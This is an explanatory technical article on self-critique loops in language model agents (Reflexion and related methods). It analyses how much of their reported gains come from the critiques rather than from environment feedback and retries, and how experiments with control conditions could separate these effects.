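# Verbal self-critique in language model agents and its dependence on environment feedback

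## What a self-critique loop is and where its feedback comes from

A self-critique loop gives a language model more than one try at a task. If an attempt fails, the model writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead, then reads that text before trying again. The loop changes only the prompt, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds.

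*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) popularized the loop, reporting gains on household tasks in a text simulation, questions about Wikipedia articles and programming problems. These gains are hard to interpret because a model in such a loop usually receives more than its own critique. It is also told that it has failed, may receive error messages or the results of its actions, and gets another try, which sometimes succeeds by luck.

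### The mug and the desk lamp

An agent is a language model that acts in steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The environment is whatever responds to those actions, and each text response is an observation. In an example from the appendix of *Reflexion*, the environment is a simulated room that the agent explores by typing short commands. The task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The opening text lists the furniture (a bed, two desks, six drawers, six shelves, a safe, a laundry hamper and a garbage can) but not the locations of the mug and lamp.

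The agent plans to find and take a mug, then find and use a desk lamp. It searches the drawers without success and goes to desk 1, where the observation lists six objects, including a mug and a desk lamp. It takes the mug, then writes to itself that it must now find a desk lamp and that desk 1 is a good place to start. It is already at desk 1, so the command to go there returns "Nothing happens". The agent then goes to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils. It writes that it has found a lamp, although none is listed. It tries twice to switch the lamp on, gets "Nothing happens" both times, and the attempt fails.

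An episode is a single run, from the opening text to the end. Its trajectory is the full record of the agent's notes, actions and observations. After the failure, the agent rereads the trajectory and writes a critique, which Shinn and colleagues call a reflection. In it, the agent notes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, records that the lamp was on desk 1, and plans to go there, find the lamp, then look for the mug.

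On the second attempt, the agent completes the task in three actions. It goes to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp.

The agent's mistake in the first attempt was to walk away from desk 1, where the lamp stood, and try to use the lamp from desk 2. Its plan to fetch the mug first was sound. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the simulation used here, states that in this type of task the agent must turn on the light with the object already in its hand. The second attempt followed the same plan, in the same words, and took the mug before touching the lamp. The trajectory therefore does not support the caption by Shinn and colleagues, which presents the agent as having learned from its mistake by recognising that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug.

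The second attempt did take the lamp's location from the critique. The environment had already revealed that location in the first attempt, in an observation that the agent read but didn't use. The critique was somewhat useful because it picked out this line from a long record, much of it about drawers. But a plain copy of the old trajectory would have contained the same line, and a fresh attempt with no notes might have gone to desk 1 early and succeeded. One episode isn't enough to tell whether the second attempt succeeded because of the critique's selection, the information already in the trajectory, or simply another try.

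The environment also contributed to the confusion. Shridhar and colleagues explain that ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" both when an action fails and when it changes nothing. At desk 1 the reply meant that the agent had already arrived, and at desk 2 it meant that there was no lamp to switch on. An agent that reads only the latest reply cannot tell these cases apart.

### Detecting a failure, locating its cause, suggesting a repair

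Feedback can detect that an attempt failed, locate the cause, and suggest a repair, meaning something different to do next time. In the mug episode, the feedback correctly detected the failure, but the cause it identified was wrong. The repair it suggested was right in the one part that mattered.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) gives exact definitions of detection, localisation and correction for mathematics problems. A model receives a problem P and writes a solution S with steps s₁ to sₙ and a final answer A. The correct answer is A*. Detection means predicting whether S is correct. Localisation means naming the step k at which the first error occurs. Correction means producing a new solution S′ whose answer equals A*.

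For agents, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the failing step e as the earliest step in the transcript whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. A method's score is the probability that its predicted step ê equals e. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the general problem of working out which earlier action caused the final success or failure is called credit assignment.

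The definition is harder to apply than it looks. In the mug episode, the natural choice for e is the move to desk 2, but the agent could have walked back, so another reader might choose the later note in which it claims to have found a lamp there. That episode is short, whereas *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes trajectories of dozens or even hundreds of steps, for which labels of the decisive step are costly and often ambiguous.

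A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected step-by-step solutions with the first mistake marked and asked five models of the time to find it. The best, GPT-4, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. When the researchers supplied the true location, accuracy rose on all five types of problem. But a wrong location can make correction less successful. Li had three older models guess where their own errors were and use those guesses to correct them. The share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. It rose for the third model, DeepSeek, but that result is based on only 30 errors.

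A later experiment points to detecting wrong answers as the weak point. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write their reasoning as a chain of separate steps. An oracle, a program with access to the correct answer, flagged wrong answers. The model then identified the first bad step and resumed from the step before it. Accuracy rose by 20–40%, and restarting before the first error succeeded two to four times as often as restarting after it.

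The researchers then removed the oracle and let each model judge its own answers. On average, a single check flagged 68.3% of the wrong answers, but it also flagged about a third of the right ones. The full loop made 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues, however, got a net gain without the oracle by returning to the first answer whenever the loop ended without the model accepting a solution.

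### When information from outside is necessary

Whether a job needs information from outside the model depends on how much of the answer is already in the prompt. Five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, come up again and again in this research, and they differ on exactly this point:

- Blocksworld, which *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes as a classical planning puzzle, asks for a sequence of moves (pick up, put down, stack, unstack) that turns one arrangement of lettered blocks into another.
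- HumanEval asks for the body of a Python function that does what a short description in English requires, and unit tests, small programs that compare the function's output with the expected output, decide whether it works.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, contains 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia that require facts from more than one document.
- ALFWorld sets household tasks in simulated rooms, such as heating an object and putting it in its place.
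- *WebShop* (2022) simulates an online shop in which the agent must buy a product that matches a written instruction.

The Blocksworld prompt in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) contains everything needed to check a plan: the starting position, the goal and the rules, for instance that the hand can hold only one block at a time and that a block with another on top of it can't be moved. A patient reader could follow a plan move by move on paper, find the first illegal move and replace it, so a model that fails at this lacks skill rather than information.

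HumanEval is close to that case, since the description usually specifies what the function should do. Running the code still helps because it immediately shows what the program does with a given input. On HotpotQA, by contrast, a model that has a fact wrong may reread its answer many times without finding the error. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot identify what is missing.

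Agents in ALFWorld and WebShop depend even more on the environment, because they can't work out from general knowledge where the lamp is in a particular room or which products the shop has in stock. An agent may be able to find a mistake just by rereading its trajectory, but the observations in that trajectory came from the environment. If the repair depends on the lamp's position, the agent has to get that position from an observation or guess it.

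### Three sources of feedback

The most restricted kind of loop is intrinsic self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a model trying to fix its first answer using only its own capabilities, without outside feedback. The paper found that the models of 2023 did this poorly on reasoning problems. Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer against the prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on logical formulas, where the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every condition. Reviewing their first answers removed about 66% of the errors on average. The same models gained much less on exam questions requiring expert knowledge.

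Another kind of loop adds an oracle signal, a success signal computed from the correct answer or the true outcome. In the HotpotQA runs of Shinn and colleagues, a program compared each answer with the stored correct one and reported to the agent whether they matched. One question was which profession the writers John Lanchester and Alan Dean Foster have in common. The agent answered "novelist and screenwriter" and received the signal that this was incorrect. In its critique, it said it should not have assumed that the two men shared a profession, although the question stated that they do. It also planned to research both authors better, although it had no search tool in this setting. Its next answer, "novelist", was correct.

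The signal in that example carried a single bit of information, which was useful because it ruled out one answer and justified a second try. It also determined when the loop stopped, which protects a right answer from further revision. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls such set-ups unrealistic for the same reason.

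Critiques can also draw on observations and error messages, as in the mug episode or a programming loop where the interpreter (the program that runs the code) reports which test failed and with what output. Sometimes only part of the feedback comes from outside the model. In the programming runs of *Reflexion*, the model wrote its own unit tests and the interpreter ran them, so only the results came from outside. If a test is wrong, an accurate result will mislead the model. Even when the message is correct, the model must still work out the cause, and it can get the cause wrong, as it did with the mug. Tayal and colleagues name this misattribution as the main weakness of critique that relies on tools.

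One method can use several of these sources. Kamoi and colleagues list Reflexion's HotpotQA runs under oracle feedback and its household and programming runs under external tools. In the household runs, the ALFWorld environment also signaled when a task was done. It is safer to classify each experiment than each method, because the statement "Reflexion works" doesn't specify which feedback was responsible for the result.

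### Why the source matters for training critics

The central question about self-critique loops is how much of their gain comes from the critique, and how much from environment feedback and extra tries. The answer determines the possible uses of a trained critic, a model whose weights have been trained to judge or criticise attempts. Environments are often slow or expensive to run, and some actions on a live website cannot be undone. Developers could train a critic and use the environment less often if good critiques produce most of the gain. But if most of it comes from facts like the position of the lamp, even a good critic cannot supply them without observing the room.

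The question also affects such a critic's training data. A simple way to build that data is to keep only the critiques that came before a successful attempt. The mug critique would pass that filter. A critic trained on many critiques like it could learn to recommend looking for the lamp first, but would get no training signal that the agent should have stayed at the desk.

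## Building a Reflexion agent and finding where the environment enters

Reflexion splits the loop among three roles. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the reflection model writes the critique. Shinn and colleagues describe these as separate models, but one language model can fill all three roles with different prompts. The agent's only memory between attempts is a short list of critiques.

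### The algorithm

```
memory = empty list
repeat until the trials run out:
    put the task back in its starting state
    trajectory = ACTOR(task, memory)
    score      = EVALUATOR(trajectory)
    if score means success: stop
    critique   = REFLECT(trajectory, score, memory)
    memory     = the last Ω critiques, including the new one
```

On the first trial the memory is empty, so the actor has only the task and a few worked examples. In the household and shopping tasks it follows ReAct, an earlier prompting method in which the model alternates short written thoughts with actions. The evaluator scores the finished trajectory, often just as pass or fail. The reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the older critiques, then writes a new critique. In the code that Shinn and colleagues released, the ALFWorld prompt instructs the model to write a concise new plan that names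 the specific actions the agent should have taken. The memory holds at most Ω critiques, usually one to three, because the models of 2023 accepted only fairly short prompts.

The model's weights never change, so erasing the agent's memory returns it to its state at the start of the first trial. The memory is also limited to a single task. The agent cannot use a critique about one ALFWorld room in another room, and the programming agent discards its critiques after each problem.

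Outside information can enter this loop at only two lines. The actor receives observations while it works, and the evaluator may receive a verdict from a simulator or an answer key. The reflection model has no contact with the environment and works only with the information from those two lines. The environment also restores its starting state before each new attempt.

### What came from outside in each setting

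The ALFWorld simulator returns observations and signals success but never failure, so Shinn and colleagues needed a rule for when to stop an attempt. Their rule ends the attempt and calls for a critique if the agent repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model as the judge. The rule requires no knowledge of the solution, but the completion signal does, because it comes from a program that tracks the true state of the room. That signal determines which tasks the agent tries again.

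The HotpotQA agents came in three versions. One had only the question, one also had the Wikipedia passages containing the answer, and one could search Wikipedia. All three received the oracle signal, which marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the stored one. That signal was the only outside feedback for the agent with just the question, while the searching agent also received its search results.

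One question asked the searching agent which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. The agent's first search returned the film's cast from Wikipedia, including Sam Kelly. It then looked up Gorden Kaye, the star of the sitcom, who was not in that list, and answered with his role. The agent received a signal, based on the answer key, that this was wrong. Its critique recommended searching for Gorden Kaye again, which would have repeated the mistake. On its next attempt, the agent looked up Sam Kelly instead and answered correctly.

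The programming agent gets much less help judging whether its function is correct. It writes tests from an English description of the function, each pairing an input with the output it expects. A filter discards tests that are not valid code, and the agent keeps at most six of the rest. The interpreter then runs the function on them. If a test fails, the agent reads the result, writes a critique and revises the function. Because the expected outputs are the model's own guesses, the agent can misjudge its function even when the interpreter makes no error.

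### The 2023 scores

The main results below are now dated. The programming rows also include MBPP, a collection of short Python problems written by crowd workers, and a set of 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode. Rust is another programming language.

| Task | Baseline | Reflexion | What the baseline could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | about 75% | 97% | reset and retry |
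| HotpotQA with search, GPT-4 | 39% | 51% | retry |
| HotpotQA with passages, GPT-4 | 68% | 80% | retry |
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | one attempt |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | one attempt |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | one attempt |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | one attempt |
| LeetCode, hard | 7.5% | 15.0% | one attempt |

The ALFWorld figure means the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks at some point in twelve trials. The baseline agent followed the same rule for abandoning an attempt, but then reset the room and started again without a critique, and it stopped improving between trials six and seven. Because both agents could retry, this comparison is better evidence about the effect of critiques than the programming rows, where the baseline had a single attempt.

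The 97% also depends on the model and the number of trials. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of agent on ALFWorld with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its success rate rose from 40.3% on the first attempt to 54.4% after three retries. On HotpotQA, retrying alone did not help the baselines of Shinn and colleagues, which never solved a question they had failed on the first try.

Reflexion made no clear difference on WebShop. The researchers ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its critiques were unhelpful. They suggest that the shop's search engine requires varied and precise queries, whereas ALFWorld's observations show which actions are possible and a loose search is more likely to work on Wikipedia. A small open model, StarChat-beta, also gained nothing on HumanEval, scoring 26% with and without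 Reflexion.

### Why the agent lost ground on MBPP

Shinn and colleagues blame the MBPP result on false acceptance, where a wrong program passes all the tests the agent wrote for it. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP and 1.4% on HumanEval. The agent submits its program as soon as the tests pass, so nothing later in the loop can catch the error. If those rates held, an agent that got every program past its own tests would score only about 84% on MBPP and nearly 99% on HumanEval.

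This low ceiling explains why the agent had little to gain, but not why it fell below its baseline. Wrongly accepting a first program cannot lower the score, because the program was already wrong. Unless the two runs started from different programs, the agent must also have replaced correct programs with wrong ones. Such a replacement begins with a false rejection, in which a correct program fails a faulty test. False rejections were common. Of the programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% on MBPP and 40% on HumanEval were correct.

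Shinn and colleagues considered false rejection the lesser problem, since the agent might notice that the test was at fault and leave its program alone. Work on later models gives mixed support at best. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests per problem, run their programs on them and attempt repairs. One of their examples asks for a function that rotates the digits of a number, but reverses them if the shift is larger than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returned 54321, but the model's test expected 51234. The program did have a bug, at a shift of exactly 5, but none of the three tests shown covers that case. An agent that trusts the failure message will start changing the code for larger shifts, which was already correct.

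GPT-4o predicted the right output for about 90% of its HumanEval tests, but only 59% of its sets of ten tests had no errors. If errors fell at random, about 34% of the sets would have had none, so the errors cluster on certain problems. The weakest of the four models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote 44.5% of its sets without errors.

Chen and colleagues also ran the loop with correct tests. On an extended version of HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% of the problems at the first attempt. After two rounds of repair with details of each failure, it reached 94.5% with correct tests but fell to 79.3% with tests it had written itself. GPT-4o started at 87.8% and rose to 92.1% with correct tests but fell to 85.4% with its own. In both conditions the interpreter ran the code and the model read accurate reports of what the code returned, so the gap comes from the source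 of the expected values.

When a model tested its own programs, its rejections were more often correct on hard problems. On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition tasks, GPT-4o got most programs right on the first try, so about 87% of the programs its tests rejected were actually correct. On the hard problems nearly every program was wrong, and only about 6% of the rejected programs were correct. A faulty test does little damage to a program that is already wrong. When GPT-4o was told only whether its program had passed or failed, its score on problems of medium difficulty rose from 33.1% to 41.1% after one round, and its score on the easy ones held steady. When it also read the details of each failed test, its score on the easy problems fell from 89.3% to 85.5%, because some of that feedback was false.

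One way to avoid this problem is to drop the expected values. Chen and colleagues let the model read the values of the program's variables during execution, without a pass-or-fail result, and found that this worked better than feedback from tests the model wrote itself. The model still has to decide whether those values look right.

Accounts differ on which tests triggered repairs in the original Reflexion experiment. Chen and colleagues say it was the hidden tests used for scoring, while Shinn and colleagues say it was tests the agent wrote itself. In Shinn and colleagues' released code, a critique follows a failed run of the self-written tests, but the program must also pass the hidden tests before one of the loops ends, so the hidden tests may have influenced when the agent stopped. The drop in the MBPP score fits Shinn and colleagues' account better, because a loop that repaired only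 programs that failed the hidden tests would never have changed a correct program and so could not have lowered the score.

### Choices for the builder

Anyone who builds such an agent has to settle five things.

- **Trigger.** The agent can write a critique after a failed attempt, after every draft, or in the middle of an attempt when it seems stuck.
- **Evaluator.** An answer key, a simulator, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or a language model can decide what counts as failure. False acceptance ends the loop too early, while false rejection costs another attempt and exposes a right solution to revision. Without any tests to tell it when to stop, the Rust agent did worse than a single attempt.
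- **Stored content.** The HotpotQA code of Shinn and colleagues offers four settings for what the next attempt reads: nothing, the last attempt, the critique, or both. In their own comparison, critiques added eight percentage points to what the last attempt alone gave.
- **Memory size.** Shinn and colleagues kept three critiques for ALFWorld and HotpotQA and one for programming. Nothing in the loop checks a critique before storing it, so three versions of the same mistake can fill the memory.
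- **Stopping rule.** The ALFWorld agent stops when the simulator reports success or the trials run out, the HotpotQA agent after a right answer or three failures in a row, and the programming agent when its tests pass.

*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for operating web pages that departs far from the original in these choices. It sorts the ways a trial can end into six types and gives each its own reflection prompt. The agent can detect some endings, such as returning to an earlier screen or taking an action that changes nothing, by comparing the code of the pages, without an answer key. For others, such as a plain failure, it depends on the environment to report whether the trial succeeded.

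Their agent's critiques are also more specific than a paragraph of advice, since each names the step that went wrong and the action to take there instead. In early trials, Li and colleagues found that even a strong model could read such advice and still repeat the mistake, or stray from the earlier steps before reaching the one that needed correcting. They therefore made the agent replay the earlier steps and then take the new action. They also prevented it from repeating any click that had already failed at that step. When a critique changed an early step, the system deleted the critiques for all later steps, since the agent might now see different screens. This memory can hold an entry for every step of the task, but it relies on the environment responding to the replayed steps in the same way.

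### How Self-Refine, CRITIC and ExpeL differ

Three other designs from 2023 also turn feedback into text for the model to read, but they let the environment in at different places.

| Design | From outside | What the model reads next | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | observations, and usually a verdict | the last one to three critiques | on success, or when the trials run out |
| Self-Refine | nothing | all earlier drafts and feedback | when its feedback contains a stop signal, or after four rounds |
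| CRITIC | search results or program output | the latest answer and its critique | when the critique approves, the answer stops changing, or the rounds run out |
| ExpeL | observations, and verdicts on training tasks only | general rules and similar successful trajectories | after one attempt |

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tests self-critique in its purest form, using the same model to write a draft, comment on it and revise it. This worked well where a reader can see from the text what is missing. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% on a task that asks for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. On maths problems its score barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was detecting errors, as ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of the maths cases. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the maths gain exceeded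 five percentage points.

In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model consults the environment while it writes the critique, by searching Google or running a program, and the results go directly into the critique. Reflexion's reflection model can only reread old observations, whereas this critic can look up a missing fact. On HotpotQA, ChatGPT's F1 score, which measures overlap with the words of the right answer, rose from 42.8 to 52.9. It reached only 46.1 when the model had to invent its own evidence instead of searching. The tool mattered less on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems that the model solved by writing short programs. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. The smaller effect makes sense, because a maths problem can usually be checked from the prompt alone.

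ExpeL moves the retries to a training phase. Zhao and colleagues first ran Reflexion on a set of training tasks and kept both the failed and the successful trajectories. A model then compared failures with successes on the same task, looked for patterns across successes on different tasks, and edited a list of general rules. Each new rule starts with a score of two, which rises when the model endorses or rewrites the rule and falls when it disagrees. A rule is removed when its score reaches zero. On a new task, the agent reads the whole list and successful trajectories from similar tasks, and gets one try.

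With this preparation, ExpeL solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt, compared with 40% for ReAct alone and 54% for Reflexion after three retries. ExpeL still depended heavily on the environment's feedback, which determined which trajectories counted as successes. When Zhao and colleagues added the critiques to the trajectories from which the model drew its rules, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, close to the 28% of an agent with no rules. They suspect that invented details in the critiques misled the model.

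### The pattern in agents of 2025 and 2026

Many later agents run the loop inside a single attempt. The survey by Tayal and colleagues describes a coding agent that receives a bug report, edits the program, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own change and tries again. The agent doesn't need to start over because it can edit the file again. If the tests belong to the project, their expected values also come from outside the model, which removes the main weakness of Reflexion's programming setup. Developers can later use the agent's successful and failed trajectories to train the model.

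Smart homes are a less favourable case because no test suite checks whether the agent has done what the resident wanted. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes an agent that controls devices through the open-source system Home Assistant. After every action, a language model checks the trajectory for confused thoughts and repeated errors. If it finds any, the agent writes a critique and reads it before its next action. The agent's memory holds three critiques. Home Assistant supplies the observations, but only a language model judges whether the agent has gone wrong.

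In their pseudocode, a running score triggers the critiques. The score starts at one, and after each action the program multiplies it by the evaluator's new verdict, either one or zero. Since the score never resets, one false rejection early in the task is enough to keep it at zero and make the agent write a critique after every remaining action.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 250 requests that involve several devices, comparing the agent's commands with the correct list. GPT-5 mini scored 86.2 out of 100 when it answered in one go, 85.3 as a ReAct agent and 84.7 with Reflexion added. For all six models, Reflexion scored within about 1.2 points of ReAct, well below the margin of error of roughly six points. On 25 harder cases, such as recovering from a power failure, the best strategy differed between models and the margins of error were wider. The ReAct agents had the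 same access to Home Assistant's responses as the Reflexion agents, and the critiques added no measurable benefit.

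## Designing a test that separates the critique from the environment signal

The smart-home study had a control agent that wrote no critiques. Many reports of self-critique instead compare the score after several attempts with the score after one, which doesn't separate the effect of the critiques from the effects of the environment's feedback and the extra attempts. A useful experiment varies these three factors one at a time.

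### What extra attempts achieve on their own

The usual score is the share of tasks solved so far. If a simulator or answer key reports success without error, and the agent stops working on a task once it succeeds, this score cannot fall. The agent gets another guess at each unsolved task, so the score rises whenever a guess succeeds, whatever the critiques contain.

Blind retry, a new attempt from the original prompt with no critique and no record of earlier attempts, measures how much of the rise comes from guessing. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

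1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.4 and four attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Suppose critiques raise the chance of success on each of the three retries to 0.5. All four attempts then fail with probability 0.6 × 0.5³ = 0.075, so the agent solves 92.5% of the tasks. A before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 52.5 points, from 40% to 92.5%. Blind retry alone would produce 47 of those points, and the critiques would add the other 5.5.

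The formula treats all tasks as equally hard. If half the tasks have p = 0.7 and the other half p = 0.1, the average is still 0.4, but four attempts solve only 67% of them, because most of the retries go to tasks the agent can rarely do. The gap can be much larger in practice. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-4o mini on 100 HotpotQA questions with up to five blind attempts each. The model answered 36 correctly on the first attempt. At that rate the formula predicts 89% after five attempts, but the measured figure was 50%. An experimenter therefore has to run the blind retries, because the first-attempt score does not predict their results.

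The retries also need enough randomness to differ from one another. A model that always chooses the most likely next word will mostly repeat its first answer, which makes blind retry look useless and any critique look good by comparison.

Scores can rise through selection even when the changes between attempts do nothing on average. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) studied logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code after a model has diagnosed one of their failures. The system keeps an archive of agents and is more likely to build on those with high scores. In a simulation where the true effect of edits averaged zero, the best agent reached a median score of 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the best real agent. In a version that always continued from the latest working agent, and so did not select by score, the simulated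 agent reached 0.24 and the real one 0.23. The simulation took its noise and spread from the same runs, so it shows that selection is enough to explain the rise but does not rule out that the diagnoses helped.

### When the agent judges its own attempts

Without a perfect check, a correct answer is no longer safe. Let a be the chance that the agent rejects a right answer (false rejection) and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one (false acceptance). If it rejects its first answer, it makes one revision, which is right with probability q regardless of whether the first answer was right. There are four possible paths:

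| First answer | Verdict | Probability | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | accept | p(1 − a) | always |
| right | reject | pa | with probability q |
| wrong | accept | (1 − p)b | never |
| wrong | reject | (1 − p)(1 − b) | with probability q |

The final accuracy is p(1 − a) + paq + (1 − p)(1 − b)q. Subtracting the original accuracy p leaves the change:

(1 − p)(1 − b)q − pa(1 − q).

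The first term counts wrong answers that the agent catches and repairs, and the second counts right answers that it replaces with wrong ones. One revision helps only if the first term is larger. With p = q = 0.4 and a = b = 0.2, the agent gains 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 19.2 points and loses 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.8, so accuracy rises from 40% to 54.4%, compared with 64% if the check were perfect.

The condition is easier to read when solved for q:

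q > pa / [pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

The right-hand side is the share of rejected answers that were correct. In the example, this share is 0.08 out of 0.56, or 14%, and revisions succeed 40% of the time. This form of the rule does not need the independence assumption, provided that q is the success rate of revisions to rejected answers.

This better explains Reflexion's loss on MBPP, where 59% of the programs that failed the agent's own tests were correct. If that rate also holds for first drafts, revisions of the failed drafts had to be correct more than 59% of the time to raise the score. Under the same assumption, the threshold was 40% on HumanEval, where the agent's score rose.

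The threshold also rises as the model improves. With a = b = 0.2 as before but p = 0.9, 69% of the rejected answers are right, because few answers are wrong to begin with. A loop that helped a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one whose self-critique is no more accurate.

If revisions are as good as first attempts (q = p), the condition reduces to a + b < 1, which means only that the verdicts must be better than chance. GPT-4's verdicts on a graph-colouring puzzle did not meet this condition in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, where it rejected 95.8% of the right solutions and accepted 6.5% of the wrong ones.

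### Control conditions

To find out what a critique contributes, an experimenter runs the full loop alongside versions that lack one ingredient or replace it.

| Condition | What the next attempt reads | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | the original task only | the value of another guess |
| Previous attempt without critique | the task and the old attempt | the effect of seeing earlier work |
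| Pass/fail only | the old attempt and the news that it failed | the value of the verdict itself |
| Error message only | the old attempt and the environment's response | facts from outside, before the model interprets them |
| Critique without outside signal | a critique based on the old attempt alone | what the model can find by rereading |
| Irrelevant or shuffled critique | a critique of similar length and format from another task | the effect of extra text as such |
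| Critique from a stronger model or a person | a better critique of the same attempt | whether the quality of the critique is the limit |

The most direct test of a critique compares the full loop with the error-message condition. Both agents receive the same facts from outside, but only the agent in the full loop gets a written interpretation of them. If the full loop also passes on the previous attempt, the control must do the same. In *DecompGym*, a recent test of coding agents, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave the reflecting agent both its previous program and advice, while the other agent started afresh. They note that this design cannot separate the effect of the program from that of the advice.

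*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an example of the missing control. Its method trains a model on pairs of attempts with a reflection in between. One variant kept both attempts but replaced the reflection with the raw first attempt and a general instruction to try again. On a small navigation game, this variant learned more slowly than the full method and ended with a lower reward, so the reflection helped more there than the first attempt alone.

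Seeing the old attempt can also make an agent perform worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models became more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message appeared in their transcript. Most of the effect came from the call itself. An experiment that adds an old attempt and a critique together could therefore find no change even if the critique helps, because the harm from the attempt cancels the benefit.

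If the agent in the previous-attempt condition gets a second try only after a failure, it can infer the verdict from being asked to try again. To hide the verdict, the experimenter would also have to ask for a second attempt after some successes.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) has the fullest set of controls among recent experiments. It used three small code models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and 290 model-problem pairs, each matching a model with a Python problem it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. Each condition allowed four new attempts. A pair counted as solved if at least one new program passed both the basic tests and a further set that no prompt revealed.

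| What the model read besides the task | Pairs solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| nothing (blind retry) | 26 |
| its own failed program | 8 |
| up to six failed tests, with the expected outputs | 15 |
| the failed program and the failed tests | 26 |
| the failed program and generic advice in the same layout | 11 |

Blind retry, which discards everything from the failed attempt, solved just as many pairs as the full package. For these models, then, the test results mainly repaired the damage from showing the failed program. A comparison of only the second and fourth conditions would miss this and show only that test results more than triple the success rate. The content of the test results did matter, because prompts with real results solved 15 more pairs than prompts with generic advice that had the same program, layout and number of bullet points. İşcan also ran blind retry with an added instruction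 saying that the previous solution had failed and asking for a different one, which made no clear difference. None of these conditions includes a critique written by a model, so the experiment measures the effect of raw feedback but not what an interpretation of it would add.

Giving the agent an irrelevant critique tests whether any extra text would have the same effect. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) argues that a critique's content deserves no credit if an empty text of the same form works as well. A programming agent could easily ignore a critique about cooking, so a critique of a different failure of the same type is a stricter control. One experiment used such a control with two small models that revised their own instructions after a failure. Qwen3-4B's repair rate was 20 percentage points higher with feedback on the actual failure than with feedback on another failure in the same category.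 For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

He also made this comparison using existing logs. The Darwin Gödel Machine randomly picks which failure to show to the model that writes the diagnosis, so the agent's other failures can serve as controls. If the diagnosis guides the edit, the edit should repair the chosen failure more often than the others. Across 145 edits, agents repaired 8.3% of the chosen failures and 11.6% of the others, which gives no evidence that the diagnoses guided the edits. The test would not detect guidance if an edit fixed a cause common to all the failures, because it would help the controls just as much.

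Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, replaced a model's critiques with those of stronger models and human programmers. A better critic may simply write out the solution, so they also checked for code or pseudocode in the 80 human critiques and found it in only 2.

When the outside signal is detailed, it helps to vary the amount of detail. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* does this by reporting only pass or fail, the first error, or all errors. In every condition, the first prompt also has to state the whole task. Huang and colleagues warn that if the critique prompt contains requirements missing from the first prompt, the critique will appear to improve the answer when the prompt has only supplied the missing instructions.

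### Matching the budgets

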